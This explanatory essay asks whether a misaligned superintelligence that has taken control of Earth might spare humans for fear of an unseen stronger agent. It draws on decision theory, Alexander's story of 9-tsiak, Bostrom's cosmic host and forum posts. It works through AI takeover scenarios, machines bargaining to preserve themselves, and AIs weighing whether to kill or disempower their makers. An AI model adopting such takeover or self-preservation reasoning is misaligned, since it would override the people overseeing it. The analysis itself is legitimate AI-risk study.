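# Could a superintelligence spare weaker agents out of fear of a stronger one it has not seen?

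## What is the argument, and what does it take for granted?

A superintelligence is an artificial agent that is better than people at almost everything, including planning and invention. Writers on AI risk commonly expect that a superintelligence that does not care about humans would use up what they need as a side effect of its own growth. Fewer writers have explored a selfish reason for it to hold back. It cannot rule out that a stronger agent exists, so it might benefit from treating weaker agents as it would want the stronger one to treat it.

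Suppose a machine that its makers switched on last year now controls every factory and weapon on Earth, and nobody can stop it from boiling the oceans to cool its computers. Its telescopes show no sign of other civilisations. But the universe is nearly fourteen billion years old, and a civilisation thousands of light years away may have built a similar machine a million years earlier. If that older machine exists, it has roughly the same power over the new one as the new one has over humans. The new machine must decide what to do with its makers before it can find out whether the older one exists. Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017) is about a similar predicament.

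An agent's rank is its place in an ordering by power, where a higher-ranked agent can help or destroy a lower-ranked one at little loss to itself. An agent's superior is any agent of higher rank, whether or not anyone has observed it. The sparing rule is to leave something of value to weaker agents, in the expectation that stronger agents do the same. The forum post *It’s a ‘superrational’ extension of the proven optimality of cooperation* gives the argument in brief: everyone is weaker than someone else, so everyone should be nice to the weak.

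### The argument in steps

The machine could reason as follows.

1. I may have a superior. This assumes that the machine gives the possibility enough weight to act on, and that the superior could one day affect something the machine cares about. A reader commenting on the forum post imagined a lion who looks around, sees no dragons and goes on eating gazelles. (See *How likely is a stronger agent that could ever arrive?* and *Could a possible simulator take the place of the stronger agent?*)

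2. My superior may reason as I do. This assumes that advanced minds with separate origins arrive at similar ways of deciding. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a post on norms among advanced civilisations, lists that convergence among the assumptions that need better grounding. (See *Does the reasoning scale down to agents as weak as humans?*)

3. If my policy is to spare the weak, my superior's policy probably is too. This assumes that both of us face the same question, what to do with those below, and that one answer serves at every rank. A rule of that sort is scale-invariant: it refers only to relative power, so it reads the same to everyone. A superior might prefer a rule with a floor, which protects near-equals and nobody else. (See *Why would an agent that does not know its own rank spare those below it?* and again the section on scaling down.)

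4. Sparing costs me little, and a superior's mercy is worth a great deal to me. This assumes that a small holding is cheap to give up and precious to keep, which is false of an agent that values its billionth galaxy as much as its first. (See *How much would each agent set aside, and which agents would accept the price?*)

5. So I spare the weak. This assumes that the machine goes through with it when the humans are at its mercy and no superior is in sight. (See *What would hold an agent to the arrangement?*)

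Together, the steps imply that the machine should spare humans when *p* × *r* × *b* > *c*. Here *p* is the probability that a stronger agent exists and can affect what the machine cares about, and *r* is the amount by which sparing humans raises the probability that this agent spares the machine. The value to the machine of what the stronger agent would then leave it is *b*, and the value it gives up by leaving something to humans is *c*.

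A superintelligence may lose very little by sparing weaker agents. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a forum post on how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized power, guesses that keeping humans alive would delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and would probably mean giving up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. If *b* is large, even a small *p* might outweigh that loss. But the argument fails if *r* is zero, whatever the value of *p*, and on one well-established theory of rational choice *r* is zero whenever the superior cannot learn what the machine did.

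### Cooperation in a single encounter

The question of whether an agent's own choice gives it reason to expect a matching choice from another agent predates any discussion of superintelligence. According to Hofstadter's *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983), Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, and Albert Tucker named it. In the cash version in Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985), two strangers each send in one word. If both send "cooperate", each gets $3. If both send "defect", each gets $1. If they differ, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. They play only once, so neither can reward or punish the other in a later round. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two careful reasoners can end up with $1 each when they could have had $3 each.

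Hofstadter then wrote to twenty friends and invited them to play a version of the game against one another. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) adapts that letter with simpler payoffs. Each of twenty people answers C or D without consulting the others. Answering C gives every other player $2, while answering D gives the player who chose it $5. The letter says that the organiser chose them because they think alike about strange problems like this one. Each player cares only about her own bank balance.

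If *k* of the other players send C, a player receives 2*k* dollars for a C of her own and 2*k* + 5 for a D. D is therefore $5 better for every value of *k*. Yet if everyone sends D, everyone gets $5, and if everyone sends C, everyone gets 19 × $2 = $38. (A lone defector would collect $43, a lone cooperator nothing.)

Hofstadter thought that his twenty friends should all cooperate. If reasoning alone settles the question, he argued, it settles it the same way for all of them, just as two schoolchildren in distant counties will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and every player prefers that everyone cooperate. He called this superrationality, which means choosing as if agents who reason as you do will choose as you do, and so cooperating even in a single encounter. Each player must rely on the others to be rational, and to rely on everyone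 else in the same way. Demski notes that Hofstadter never published a full theory of the idea and worked mainly from examples.

His friends disappointed him. His original payoffs would have given each player $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Fourteen defected and received $43 each, while six cooperated and received $15 each. The cooperators whose reasons he quotes had not followed his argument either. One tossed a coin, and another did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector.

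*Hofstadter's Superrationality*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that defecting was the right choice among those friends. On its account, only players who reason in this reflexive way will mirror a player's choice, so she has to guess how many of them there are. Suppose that *m* of the other nineteen will mirror her choice and the rest will do whatever they were going to do. In the $2 and $5 game, cooperating gains her 2*m* dollars and costs her $5, so it pays once *m* reaches three. Under Hofstadter's own payoffs, *m* must be at least seven, and higher if some of the rest would cooperate anyway. The machine with its makers at its mercy has to make a similar guess about how many of the superiors it might one day meet settle such questions as it does.

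### What each decision theory recommends

A causal decision theorist chooses the act that would cause the best outcome. Her postcard has no effect on what the other nineteen write, so she sends D. If all twenty participants reason this way, each gets $5.

An evidential decision theorist chooses the act she would most like to learn that she had done. If she sends C, people who think like her have probably sent C too. Suppose each of the others cooperates with probability *x* if she does and *y* if she does not. She expects 38*x* dollars from C and 38*y* + 5 from D, so she cooperates when *x* exceeds *y* by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points, which means the players need only be loosely alike.

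Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent instead ask which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. They compare two agents running the same procedure to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe working the same sum. A functional decision theorist who settles on C expects C wherever that procedure runs. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) extends this to agents who are merely similar. If two decisions are 80 per cent correlated, she assumes a 0.8 chance that the other agent cooperates when she does. If this holds for all nineteen players in the letter game, and each has a 0.2 chance of cooperating when she defects, she expects $30.40 from C and $12.60 from D. In a prisoner's dilemma against a causal decision theorist, she defects.

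Evidential and functional reasoners can make the same choice for different reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a world in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. The standard evidential reasoner gives up smoking because lighting a cigarette would be evidence that she has the lesion. The functional reasoner smokes because the lesion doesn't depend on how she makes decisions. An evidential superintelligence could therefore treat any correlation between its own mercy and a stronger agent's as a reason to spare weaker agents, while a functional one would need the stronger agent's choice to depend on the same decision procedure as its own, or on an accurate model of that procedure. Nobody has made this dependence fully precise, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) suggests that doing so would take something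 like a formal theory of logical causality.

Cooperation can break down if players learn what the others are likely to do. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads a player's answer, C, and tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect and that his predictions are almost never wrong. Her own choice now gives her almost no further information about theirs. The evidential reasoner therefore changes her answer to D. Everyone else who hears similar news does the same, so the prediction comes true.

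An updateless agent would ignore the postal worker. It follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its own situation, even when doing so now leaves it worse off. Oesterheld's other example is a bet with a perfect predictor, who tosses a coin. If it lands tails, she asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, she pays the player $10,000, but only if she predicts that the player would have handed over the $100 on tails. Before the toss, being willing to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After the coin lands tails, paying only loses the player $100, but an updateless agent pays anyway. A machine that finds no stronger agent within reach is in much the same position as a player who has just seen tails.

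Updatelessness alone is not enough to produce cooperation between strangers. An updateless agent chooses its whole policy in advance, but it may still count only that policy's physical effects. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* points out that such an agent will defect against its own twin, because the agent's policy does not physically cause the twin's.

Causal decision theorists can justify cooperating in some cases by precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an action one may later have no incentive to take. If someone is going to copy such an agent tonight and make her play the letter game against the copies tomorrow, she gains by committing herself to C today, since the copies will inherit the commitment. Oesterheld adds that this gives her no reason to cooperate with minds that do not derive from her future self. Precommitment therefore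 gives her no reason to cooperate with an alien superior that fixed its policy a million years ago.

Philosophers disagree about which decision theory is right. The usual test is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she foresaw that the player would take it alone. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, while evidential and functional decision theorists take only the closed one. Oesterheld cites a survey that Bourget and Chalmers published in 2014, in which about 30 per cent of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and about 20 per cent favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both. The survey is poor evidence of how a superintelligence would decide, but it is a reason not to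 present the sparing rule as one that any rational agent must accept.

### Two ways to fear a superior

The causal form of the fear is ordinary deterrence. A superior arrives, finds out what the machine did to its makers, and reacts. *It's a 'superrational' extension of the proven optimality of cooperation* relies partly on this when it predicts that a stronger cooperator will recognise a weaker one and refrain from punishing it. A causal decision theorist can follow this reasoning, since the machine's record would help to cause the treatment it receives. The superior must arrive, be able to read the record, and care what it contains, but it need not think like the machine. It is not obvious why a superior with no interest in humans would bother to avenge them.

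In the acausal form, the machine's choice is evidence about how a superior chooses (the evidential reading) or determines how it chooses (the functional reading). The superior may never learn that humans existed, but it must be able to affect the machine or something the machine values. Otherwise its mercy would make no difference to the machine. The only causal link the argument does without is the one from the machine's decision to the superior's.

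Two hypothetical cases distinguish the causal fear from the acausal one. If the machine could erase every trace of humanity, it would have no causal reason for fear, because no evidence would be left to find, but its acausal fear would be as strong as before. If it learned instead that the stronger agent makes decisions by a method completely unlike its own, it would lose the acausal fear but could still have the causal one.

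The acausal form belongs to the broader idea of acausal trade, an exchange between agents who cannot communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do in return. Oesterheld describes an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with little suffering left. She can achieve 1 more unit of what she wants, or use the same effort to give 100 units to distant agents with other values, for instance by founding a happy society of artists and scientists. Elsewhere, an art-lover lives in a world full of interesting art and of misery she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each can give up a little of what she values in her own world and gain much more of it in the other's. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats such arrangements as a bargaining problem among agents who are unsure of one another's values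 and circumstances.

Under the sparing rule, the machine gives to humans, who have nothing to give back, and hopes to receive from a superior to whom it has given nothing. Oesterheld thinks superrational cooperation can work this way, because an agent's choice may correlate with the choices of others who can help it but whom it cannot help. He develops the point with a ladder of donors.

### Other reasons to leave humans alive

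A machine that spared humans out of kindness would do so even if it knew for certain that the universe was otherwise empty, whereas the sparing rule would then give it no reason to. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* distinguishes such intrinsic caring from compensation by outsiders, such as aliens who would pay an AI to keep humans alive. Those outsiders want humans to survive, but the sparing rule doesn't require anyone to want that. The machine and its superior may both be indifferent to humans, provided that each values its own share.

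Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, comes closer. He suggests that powerful beings elsewhere, the "cosmic host", may have preferences or agreements that amount to cosmic norms, and that there are moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects them. The rule of sparing weaker agents would be one such norm, and an agent could derive it from its own position without knowing what the host prefers.

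A superintelligence would trade with humans only as long as they had something to sell, such as labour or knowledge that it could not supply more cheaply itself. One reader of the post on superrational cooperation asked whether humans trade with mosquitoes or buffalo in any reliable way.

Fear of weaker agents can be a reason to kill them. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and that taking humans apart would probably be easier than protecting everything against whatever they built next. A superintelligence could fear both this danger and a possible stronger agent. It might then let humans live but take away their means of building a rival, which would satisfy a rule that requires only leaving weaker agents something of value.

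## Who has made the argument, and how do the versions differ?

The sparing rule is older than most of the decision theory that writers now use to defend it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, credited a "Meta-Golden Rule" to I. J. Good, the British statistician who had argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would design still better machines. Vinge paraphrased the rule as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." The attribution rests on Vinge's memory. In his notes, he writes that he clearly remembers hearing of the rule sometime in the 1960s but cannot find where Good stated it, and he asks readers for help.

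The ordinary Golden Rule tells people to treat their neighbours as they would like their neighbours to treat them, and a neighbour can usually return the favour. In Good's version, the return comes from a superior who received nothing. Good's rule also applies at any level of power, so a dog owner, a government and a superintelligence could all follow it.

Vinge called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, and added that most of his friends did not believe it because "the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate". In the inequality *p* × *r* × *b* > *c*, he had no account of *r*, the amount by which sparing the weak makes a superior's mercy more likely. But he wrote that if humans could follow the rule, that might be evidence of how plausible such kindness is in this universe. This is close to evidential reasoning, since humans have power over animals and may soon have a superior of their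 own, so they could learn from their own conduct what agents in that position tend to do. The evidence may not be reassuring, though, because Vinge had just compared the possible fate of humans in a world of superhuman minds to the way humans treat animals.

### A machine that fears its elder

In Scott Alexander's story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, following the rule benefits the agent that follows it. Alexander reposted the story in 2017, noting that he had written it about five years earlier for a website that had since gone down. The original therefore dates from around 2011 or 2012, several years before Oesterheld's paper on superrational cooperation.

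The story opens more than two billion years ago, when a species on a dying planet switches on a machine called 9-tsiak, whose only goal is to maximise a quantity called A. Within milliseconds, the machine works out that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence, since the universe is already 12.8 billion years old, and that a rival even a few days older would be unbeatable. It expects the rival to destroy both it and A.

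Its first plan is deterrence. Over thousands of years it could build weapons that ruin whole regions of space, and an elder might then grant it some territory in return for its surrender. Luke Perrin, a reader of the story, pointed out that this depends on military technology. If the weaker side could wreck 99 per cent of the stronger side's star systems, the two might split everything equally. If the weaker side could wreck only its own systems, the stronger side would have a much better bargaining position. Humans facing a superintelligence would be in the second situation or a worse one, so this kind of deterrence would not help them.

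9-tsiak sees no reason to wait until it meets an older superintelligence. It seals off part of its mind, simulates the elder it most fears, and starts issuing threats. The simulated elder, Older Brother, replies that it is frightened too. 9-tsiak objects that the oldest superintelligence in the universe has nothing to fear. Older Brother agrees that it is the oldest, but says it didn't believe that when it first woke. It had the same limited data as 9-tsiak, reached the same conclusion, and spent its first milliseconds negotiating its surrender.

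This reply makes the weapons much less important. Both machines face the same choice before either learns which of them is stronger. The older machine's reason for mercy is the fear it had early on, which it would have had even if the younger machine had no weapons.

Older Brother illustrates the point with two civilisations at about the same stage, on stars a thousand light years apart. Each sees the other as it was a thousand years ago. A superintelligence emerges at one of the stars. Either it is the first, or the other star has produced one in the last thousand years that has not arrived yet, in which case the newcomer is doomed. Older Brother puts the chance of that at 50 per cent. Each machine can therefore adopt a policy, before it finds out, of protecting the other's values if it turns out to be the stronger, provided that this is not too inconvenient. Instead of facing an even chance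 of losing everything, each becomes nearly certain that its values will survive.

The story describes two possible settlements. In a "values handshake", the machines adopt the average of their two sets of values. Suppose that one machine wants towers and the other wants mirrors. The first values a tower covered in mirrors at 80 per cent of the plain towers it could have built from the same materials, and the second values it at 80 per cent of the plain mirrors. If the stronger machine takes everything, each has an even chance of scoring 100 or 0, which is worth 50 on average. A machine with the averaged values would score plain towers at 50 and mirrored towers at 80. It would build mirrored towers, and both original machines would get 80 for certain. The gain comes from the overlap between their goals. Without any overlap, averaging would leave each with about 50, and only a machine that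 preferred a sure half to an even gamble on the whole would benefit. (See *How much would each agent set aside, and which agents would accept the price?*)

In the other settlement, the stronger machine leaves the weaker one alone in its own star system to pursue its own values and those of its creators. 9-tsiak agrees to compromises like these with every superintelligence that has made the same commitment.

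Nothing so far protects a species that has not built a superintelligence. The even odds come from assuming that the two civilisations are at the same stage, so either could be the stronger. Older Brother's last demand is that 9-tsiak also spare whatever biological civilisation would one day have created Older Brother. 9-tsiak answers that nonexistent beings have no leverage. Older Brother then threatens that, if it does exist, it will destroy any superintelligence that would have wiped out Older Brother's creators if they had not yet built it.

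9-tsiak objects that once Older Brother exists, its creators have already done their work, so carrying out the threat gains it nothing. Older Brother answers with Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her on arrival. Once in town, he has no selfish reason to pay, but a traveller who would refuse never gets the lift. Older Brother proposes to act in the same way, as if its choices now could determine whether it ever came to exist. It concedes that this may be crazy, but 9-tsiak gives in because Older Brother has the power to carry out the threat.

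9-tsiak commits to sparing the planets and biological ancestors of any potential superintelligence. It must also send them no signals and hide its engineering from them, because a vanished star, for example, could inspire a religion that changes the values they later give their own superintelligence. In 2114 a man asks a superintelligence built on Earth sixty years earlier why no aliens ever came. It answers that the prospect of its existence had kept humans safe for billions of years. In the story, an empty sky is therefore no evidence that stronger agents are absent.

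Readers objected to the last demand. Loquat pointed out that any machine considering the bargain already exists and cannot undo its creation. It might do better to make peace with other superintelligences and conquer every species that has not built one, which would also prevent new competitors from arising. Chevron answered that an Older Brother that does exist may later come looking for machines that never made the commitment. Loquat replied that this threat would take a lot of resources to carry out, and that a machine that had spent its time conquering young civilisations might have more resources than the one that came to punish it.

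Another reader, suntzuanime, proposed the opposite policy of killing every younger machine and every species that might build one. An agent of any rank could follow that rule too, so scale-invariance alone does not favour mercy. The reason for mercy in the story is that a machine ignorant of its rank would rather live among machines that spare the weak than among machines that kill them. Loquat's machine would still need a further reason to spare species that have built nothing.

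The demand also protects humans because they might build a superintelligence. Once they have built one, it is unclear whether they still qualify, because the machine's existence no longer depends on theirs. A machine that had just taken control of Earth could honour the bargain on every other inhabited planet and owe its own makers nothing. It might still count them as possible creators of a second superintelligence, which would also give it a reason to kill them.

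*The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a later essay by Alexander, explains how two agents could bargain without contact. If each has perfect copies of both minds, each can run the same negotiation in private and be confident that the other will reach the same result. 9-tsiak has much less information. It has never observed its elder, and it calls the figure in its simulation a generic model of a negotiating partner. It must use only part of its own mind to guess how a stronger one decides. If the guess is wrong, 9-tsiak has bargained with an agent that exists only in its simulation.

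### An alliance that nobody needs to meet

The forum post on superrational cooperation, quoted in the previous section, replaces the bargain between two machines with an open alliance. Any agent can work out the alliance's rules on its own and start following them. Members may never meet, but if they do, they recognise and help one another. The central rule is Good's, and the author presents it as insurance.

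This version explains most directly why the rule should be scale-invariant. If superintelligences agree to cooperate with one another and exclude everything at or below human intelligence, nothing stops stronger superintelligences from forming their own alliance with a higher threshold. An agent that accepts a cut-off accepts a principle that stronger agents could use against it, and the author concludes that only a rule with no cut-off removes the threat. This assumes that any cut-off could as easily have been higher (see *Does the reasoning scale down to agents as weak as humans?*). The author also considers alliances based on shared goals, but argues that they would fight until one remained and that an agent joining one would probably end up on a losing side.

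The alliance's members give the weak modest protection on small "islands of bloom", which take few resources to maintain, and put most of their effort into defence and growth. The machines that weak civilisations have built would join that effort. The author expects an AI that is only half convinced to do less, leaving humans with a future that is neither an apocalypse nor a utopia.

The alliance also needs protection from cheats, so the author imagines something like an immune system, with networks of investigators and zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a claim is true without revealing anything else. These measures require members to meet, inspect one another and sometimes fight, so much of this version is ordinary deterrence.

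The post relies heavily on the claim that game theory has proved cooperation optimal. Its advice is to be nice, forgiving, retaliatory and clear, which is advice for players who meet repeatedly. Retaliation is useful there because each player can hurt the other in a later round, whereas humans could do almost nothing to a superintelligence that cheated them. It is also unclear whether the alliance would win its wars. One commenter imagined two civilisations with the same starting point, one that uses resources to accommodate weaker allies and one that seizes whatever it can, and could not tell which would prevail when they met. The author agreed that the answer was unclear and suggested that the alliance should concentrate on gaining power first. That might help the alliance survive, but it would also give members an excuse to keep postponing their generosity.

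### Norms that come from above

Bostrom addresses the people who will build a superintelligence, whereas Alexander's story and the alliance are addressed to the machine. Bostrom's "cosmic host" is the group of beings whose preferences prevail at the largest scale. Its members might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, simulators or a god. Some may be permanently out of reach of Earth, and the members need not agree with one another on anything.

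A host that cannot reach a machine today might still affect it in two ways. They could meet later, for instance if the machine expands into space. Or the host could control places that the machine cares about, and decide what to do there by predicting how the machine behaves at home. Bostrom adds a case with three parties, in which one member of the host may want a distant agent to act in a certain way because a second member will model that agent and adjust its own conduct in response. The first member could therefore want a machine to spare humans without caring about humans, as long as it cared how the second responded to machines that kill their makers.

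But Bostrom does not derive a duty to spare the weak from this. He suggests that cosmic norms might let a good "cosmic citizen" use a certain portion of its resources for its own purposes, whereas under the sparing rule the machine itself decides how much to leave to others. He also lists several ways the host might weigh its members' interests, including one vote per person, one vote per civilisation, one vote per joule of free energy, and more votes for the powerful. Humans would do much better under the first than under the last two. Bostrom thinks that humans should not simply pick the scheme they find fairest and insist on it.

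Some of his reasons for obeying cosmic norms have nothing to do with fear. For example, a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment may have a moral reason to leave the window open if everyone else has asked for it, even if he is strong enough to keep it shut. A machine that cared only about its own goals would respond only to the prudential reasons.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* distinguishes norms from domination. A norm lasts because several parties expect one another to comply. The post calls a rule domination when it rests only on one side's power to enforce it with almost no effort. By that test, no norm could hold between a superintelligence and humans alone, since humans could not make the superintelligence comply. A norm of sparing humans would have to hold among superintelligences, much as disputes over whaling can take place between governments.

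According to the post, civilisations that meet could negotiate such norms, but they might be able to verify only what happens near their shared borders, and the humans might live far from those borders. Civilisations that never meet could still predict one another and settle on matching policies. The post calls this the most speculative route, because minds that reason very differently would be hard to model and their choices would be only weakly correlated. It also suggests that norms could come in layers, with some binding only the most powerful civilisations. A norm against harming weaker agents could then protect near-equals at one level without protecting humans.

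### Keeping one's makers as a credential

A forum post from 2026 considers a superintelligence that does not share human values and has just taken control of Earth. It argues that such a machine should adopt a policy of preserving its "progenitors", the species that built it. In this version, the unseen agents do not have to be stronger than the machine. They could be equals, younger civilisations that have yet to appear, or simulators. The argument requires only that the machine might one day want something from them, such as peace, trade or a place in a coalition.

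Such strangers might see a machine that killed its makers as ruthless or unable to plan ahead, and might shun or attack it. Some might also be loyal to their own makers and therefore inclined to punish the machine. That loyalty would give a stronger agent a motive to avenge humans, which the causal form of the argument otherwise lacks.

The author accepts that the gesture may be too cheap to prove much. A rich person who gives away a tiny fraction of a fortune reveals little about her character, and a machine that keeps a few humans alive reveals little about its own. More generous treatment would be a more reliable signal, but the machine would have to pay for it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that superintelligences might be able to inspect one another's minds, which would make signals of this kind unnecessary. The author replies that a machine would be unwise to open its mind to a stranger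 that might be stronger or deceptive, since doing so could expose weaknesses. Living, thriving makers would be visible from outside. (A machine might also fake them; see *What would hold an agent to the arrangement?*)

Whether the machine spares humans depends on how it makes decisions. A causal decision theorist spares them only while it expects this to bring about something it wants, such as peaceful relations with another civilisation. An evidential decision theorist might go either way. Sparing its makers would be evidence that it will fare well among other civilisations, but killing them would be evidence that it is a ruthless and efficient maximiser, which would also bode well for it if such machines tend to survive. The author thinks that a functional or updateless agent has the strongest motive to spare its makers, because its treatment of them is logically connected to how similar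 machines elsewhere treat theirs.

That last argument also needs the premise that distant machines that spare their makers would spare a weaker machine that had no part in creating them. Otherwise, only the makers benefit, and the machine on Earth gains nothing. Good's rule covers the machine on Earth because it applies to inferiors in general, whereas a machine following a rule about makers could look after its creators and still destroy every stranger it met.

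One of the author's other reasons doesn't require correlation between agents. Killing humanity is irreversible, and a machine that knows very little about the universe may prefer to keep its options open. This is a reason to delay, and it weakens as the machine learns more.

The author does not claim that the argument is likely to save humans, or that it could replace work on making AI systems safe. It offers at most "a conditional and temporary reprieve". A superintelligence might regard humans much as humans have regarded honey bees, as useful in places but irrelevant to any larger negotiation. Even a machine that adopted the policy of sparing weaker agents might keep people at bare subsistence, with no say in what happened to them.

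Later sections cover two other versions. Oesterheld asks what an agent should do if it does not know its place on a ladder of donors. Others replace the superior with a possible simulator. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces this idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. The table compares the versions covered in this section, with Alexander's story split into its two bargains.

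| Version | Who the superior is | What it spares | What enforces it | Decision theory needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good's rule, as reported by Vinge | Anyone of higher rank | Inferiors in general | Nothing specified | None stated; Vinge's hint is evidential |
| Two-star bargain in *The Demiurge’s Older Brother* | An older superintelligence | The weaker machine's values or its star system | Each machine's prediction that the other has made the same commitment | Updateless, since the stronger machine must keep the deal after learning that it is stronger |
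| Last demand in *The Demiurge’s Older Brother* | A superintelligence that may not exist yet | Species that might build a superintelligence | A threat to destroy machines that would not have spared them | Updateless for the agent making the threat; causal reasoning is enough for one that believes it |
| Open alliance | Any stronger member | All weaker agents, on small protected islands | Expected matching choices, plus joint action against cheats | Evidential or functional before contact; causal after it |
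| Cosmic host, in Bostrom | Civilisations, superintelligences, simulators or a god | Whatever the host's norms protect | Later contact, or the host's predictions of how the agent behaves | Causal if contact is likely; otherwise one that gives weight to being predictable |
| Preserving progenitors | Any future observer, stronger or not | The machine's own makers | Reputation, retaliation and correlated choices | Causal if observers may respond; functional or updateless for the strongest motive |

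## Why would an agent that does not know its own rank spare those below it?

The versions above mix the central claim, that one agent's mercy makes another's more likely, with weapons, reputations and loyalty to makers. Oesterheld isolates that claim in a game called the donation ladder.

### The donation ladder

A game master writes to a long list of people. Each must answer C or D without consulting the others. Answering C gives $5 to the next person down the list, and answering D gives the player $2. The first person has nobody above her who could give her the $5, and the last has nobody to give it to. No player knows her position. As in Hofstadter's letter game, the players make decisions in similar ways, and each cares only about her own bank balance.

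Suppose *n* players reason so much alike that they all give the same answer. If they all answer D, each gets $2. If they all answer C, the first gets nothing and everyone else gets $5, which averages 5(*n* − 1)/*n* dollars. That average is $4.95 with a hundred players and $2.50 with two, so a player who does not know her position should prefer C even if there is only one other player. The first player would get $2 more if they all answered D, but with a hundred players each has only a 1 per cent chance of being first.

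On the ladder, nothing a player gives can come back to her. Oesterheld contrasts this with six players in a circle, each of whom can give $5 to the next. If they play many rounds and can see how their predecessors behaved, one player's generosity can travel round the circle and return to her, so even a causal decision theorist may have a reason to give, though a single player who fails to pass it on breaks the loop. The ladder has no such loop, so a causal decision theorist answers D however many rounds there are. A superrational player gives in both games, because her own choice is evidence about what those who could give to her will choose.

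Gary Drescher argued in *Good and Real* (2006) that this kind of cooperation, which he called "subjunctive reciprocity", does not require the person one helps to be able to help in return. Oesterheld says the book's treatment is the most extensive he knows of. Drescher applies the argument to people on Earth, but Oesterheld thinks it is weak there because people usually have much better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. A machine wondering about an unseen superior has almost no evidence except its own choices.

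### How alike do the players have to be?

Suppose that the person above a player gives with probability *x* if the player gives and *y* if she does not. The difference, *x* − *y*, is *r*, the amount by which her giving raises the chance that her predecessor gives. The chance that she has a predecessor at all is (*n* − 1)/*n*. She therefore expects 5*x*(*n* − 1)/*n* dollars from C and 5*y*(*n* − 1)/*n* + 2 dollars from D. Giving is better when

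5 × *r* × (*n* − 1)/*n* > 2, or *r* > 0.4 × *n*/(*n* − 1).

With two players, *r* must exceed 0.8. With ten it must exceed about 0.444, and with a hundred about 0.404. Adding more players beyond that lowers the threshold very little, because the chance of being first is already small and the threshold cannot fall below 0.4, the ratio of the $2 to the $5.

Oesterheld derives the corresponding condition for two players who can each help the other. If each is 80 per cent likely to do whatever the other does, then *r* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and giving is worthwhile only if the recipient gains more than 5/3 of what the giver gives up. On the ladder the recipient gains two and a half times what the giver gives up, so players this similar would give.

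Replace the chance of having a predecessor with the chance of a superior, *p*, the $5 with the value of being spared, *b*, and the $2 with the cost of sparing, *c*, and the result is the first section's condition for sparing humans, *p* × *r* × *b* > *c*. If being spared is worth a thousand times what sparing costs, and the chance of a superior is one in ten, *r* need only exceed 0.01. (For the size of *b* and *c*, see *How much would each agent set aside, and which agents would accept the price?*)

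Estimating *r* is much harder. Lukas Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, imagines two agents who must each decide whether to press a button. If one button is red and the other blue, their decisions can still be strongly linked, because the colour gives neither agent a reason to choose differently. But the link breaks if one agent stands to gain from pressing and the other to lose. On the ladder, where no agent knows its own rank, rank is like the colour of the button. Outside the game, an agent that controls a galaxy may have different stakes and different information from one that controls a planet, and either difference could weaken the link.

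Gloor also points out that superrational cooperation does not require an agent to simulate anyone. 9-tsiak had to model its elder, whereas a player on the ladder treats her own decision as a prediction of what the others will decide. This requires an assumption, which Gloor calls "far from a trivial" one, that her decision is evidence of how agents will decide when they reason as she does but want different things.

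A stronger agent could often help many weaker ones at once. In Oesterheld's donation tree, a player who answers C gives $2 to each of at least three players further down the list, and a player who answers D keeps $5. One $2 gift doesn't make up for the $5 a giver gives up, but if everyone gives to three players, nearly everyone receives about three gifts. Each then gets about $6, compared with $5 if everyone refuses. For C to be the better answer, *r* must exceed roughly 5/6. If each answer of C helped thirty players, *r* would need to exceed only 1/12.

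However, a machine within reach of three superiors may need all three to spare it, whereas a player with three possible donors benefits from a cash gift from any one of them. Suppose that each superior spares the machine with probability 0.8 if it spares humans and 0.2 if it does not, and that their choices are otherwise independent. Sparing humans then raises the machine's chance of surviving all three from 0.8 per cent to 51.2 per cent, a gain of about 50 percentage points, compared with 60 for a single superior. With ten superiors, the gain is about 11 points. Having more superiors makes *p* larger but can still weaken the case for mercy, unless a merciful one would protect the machine from the others.

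### When the players know their places

Oesterheld next supposes that the players know their positions. The first player has nobody above her, so her giving cannot be evidence that anyone will give to her, and she keeps her $2. The second player can work this out, so she knows she will receive nothing whatever she does, and she keeps her $2 too. The same reasoning applies to every player down to the hundredth, so nobody gives, and the group has $200 instead of the $495 it could have had.

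This is backward induction, reasoning from the one agent whose choice is certain to what every other agent will therefore do. Game theorists use it to argue that two players should defect throughout a repeated prisoner's dilemma if they know the number of rounds. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so cooperating in the round before it cannot earn cooperation later, and so on back to the first round.

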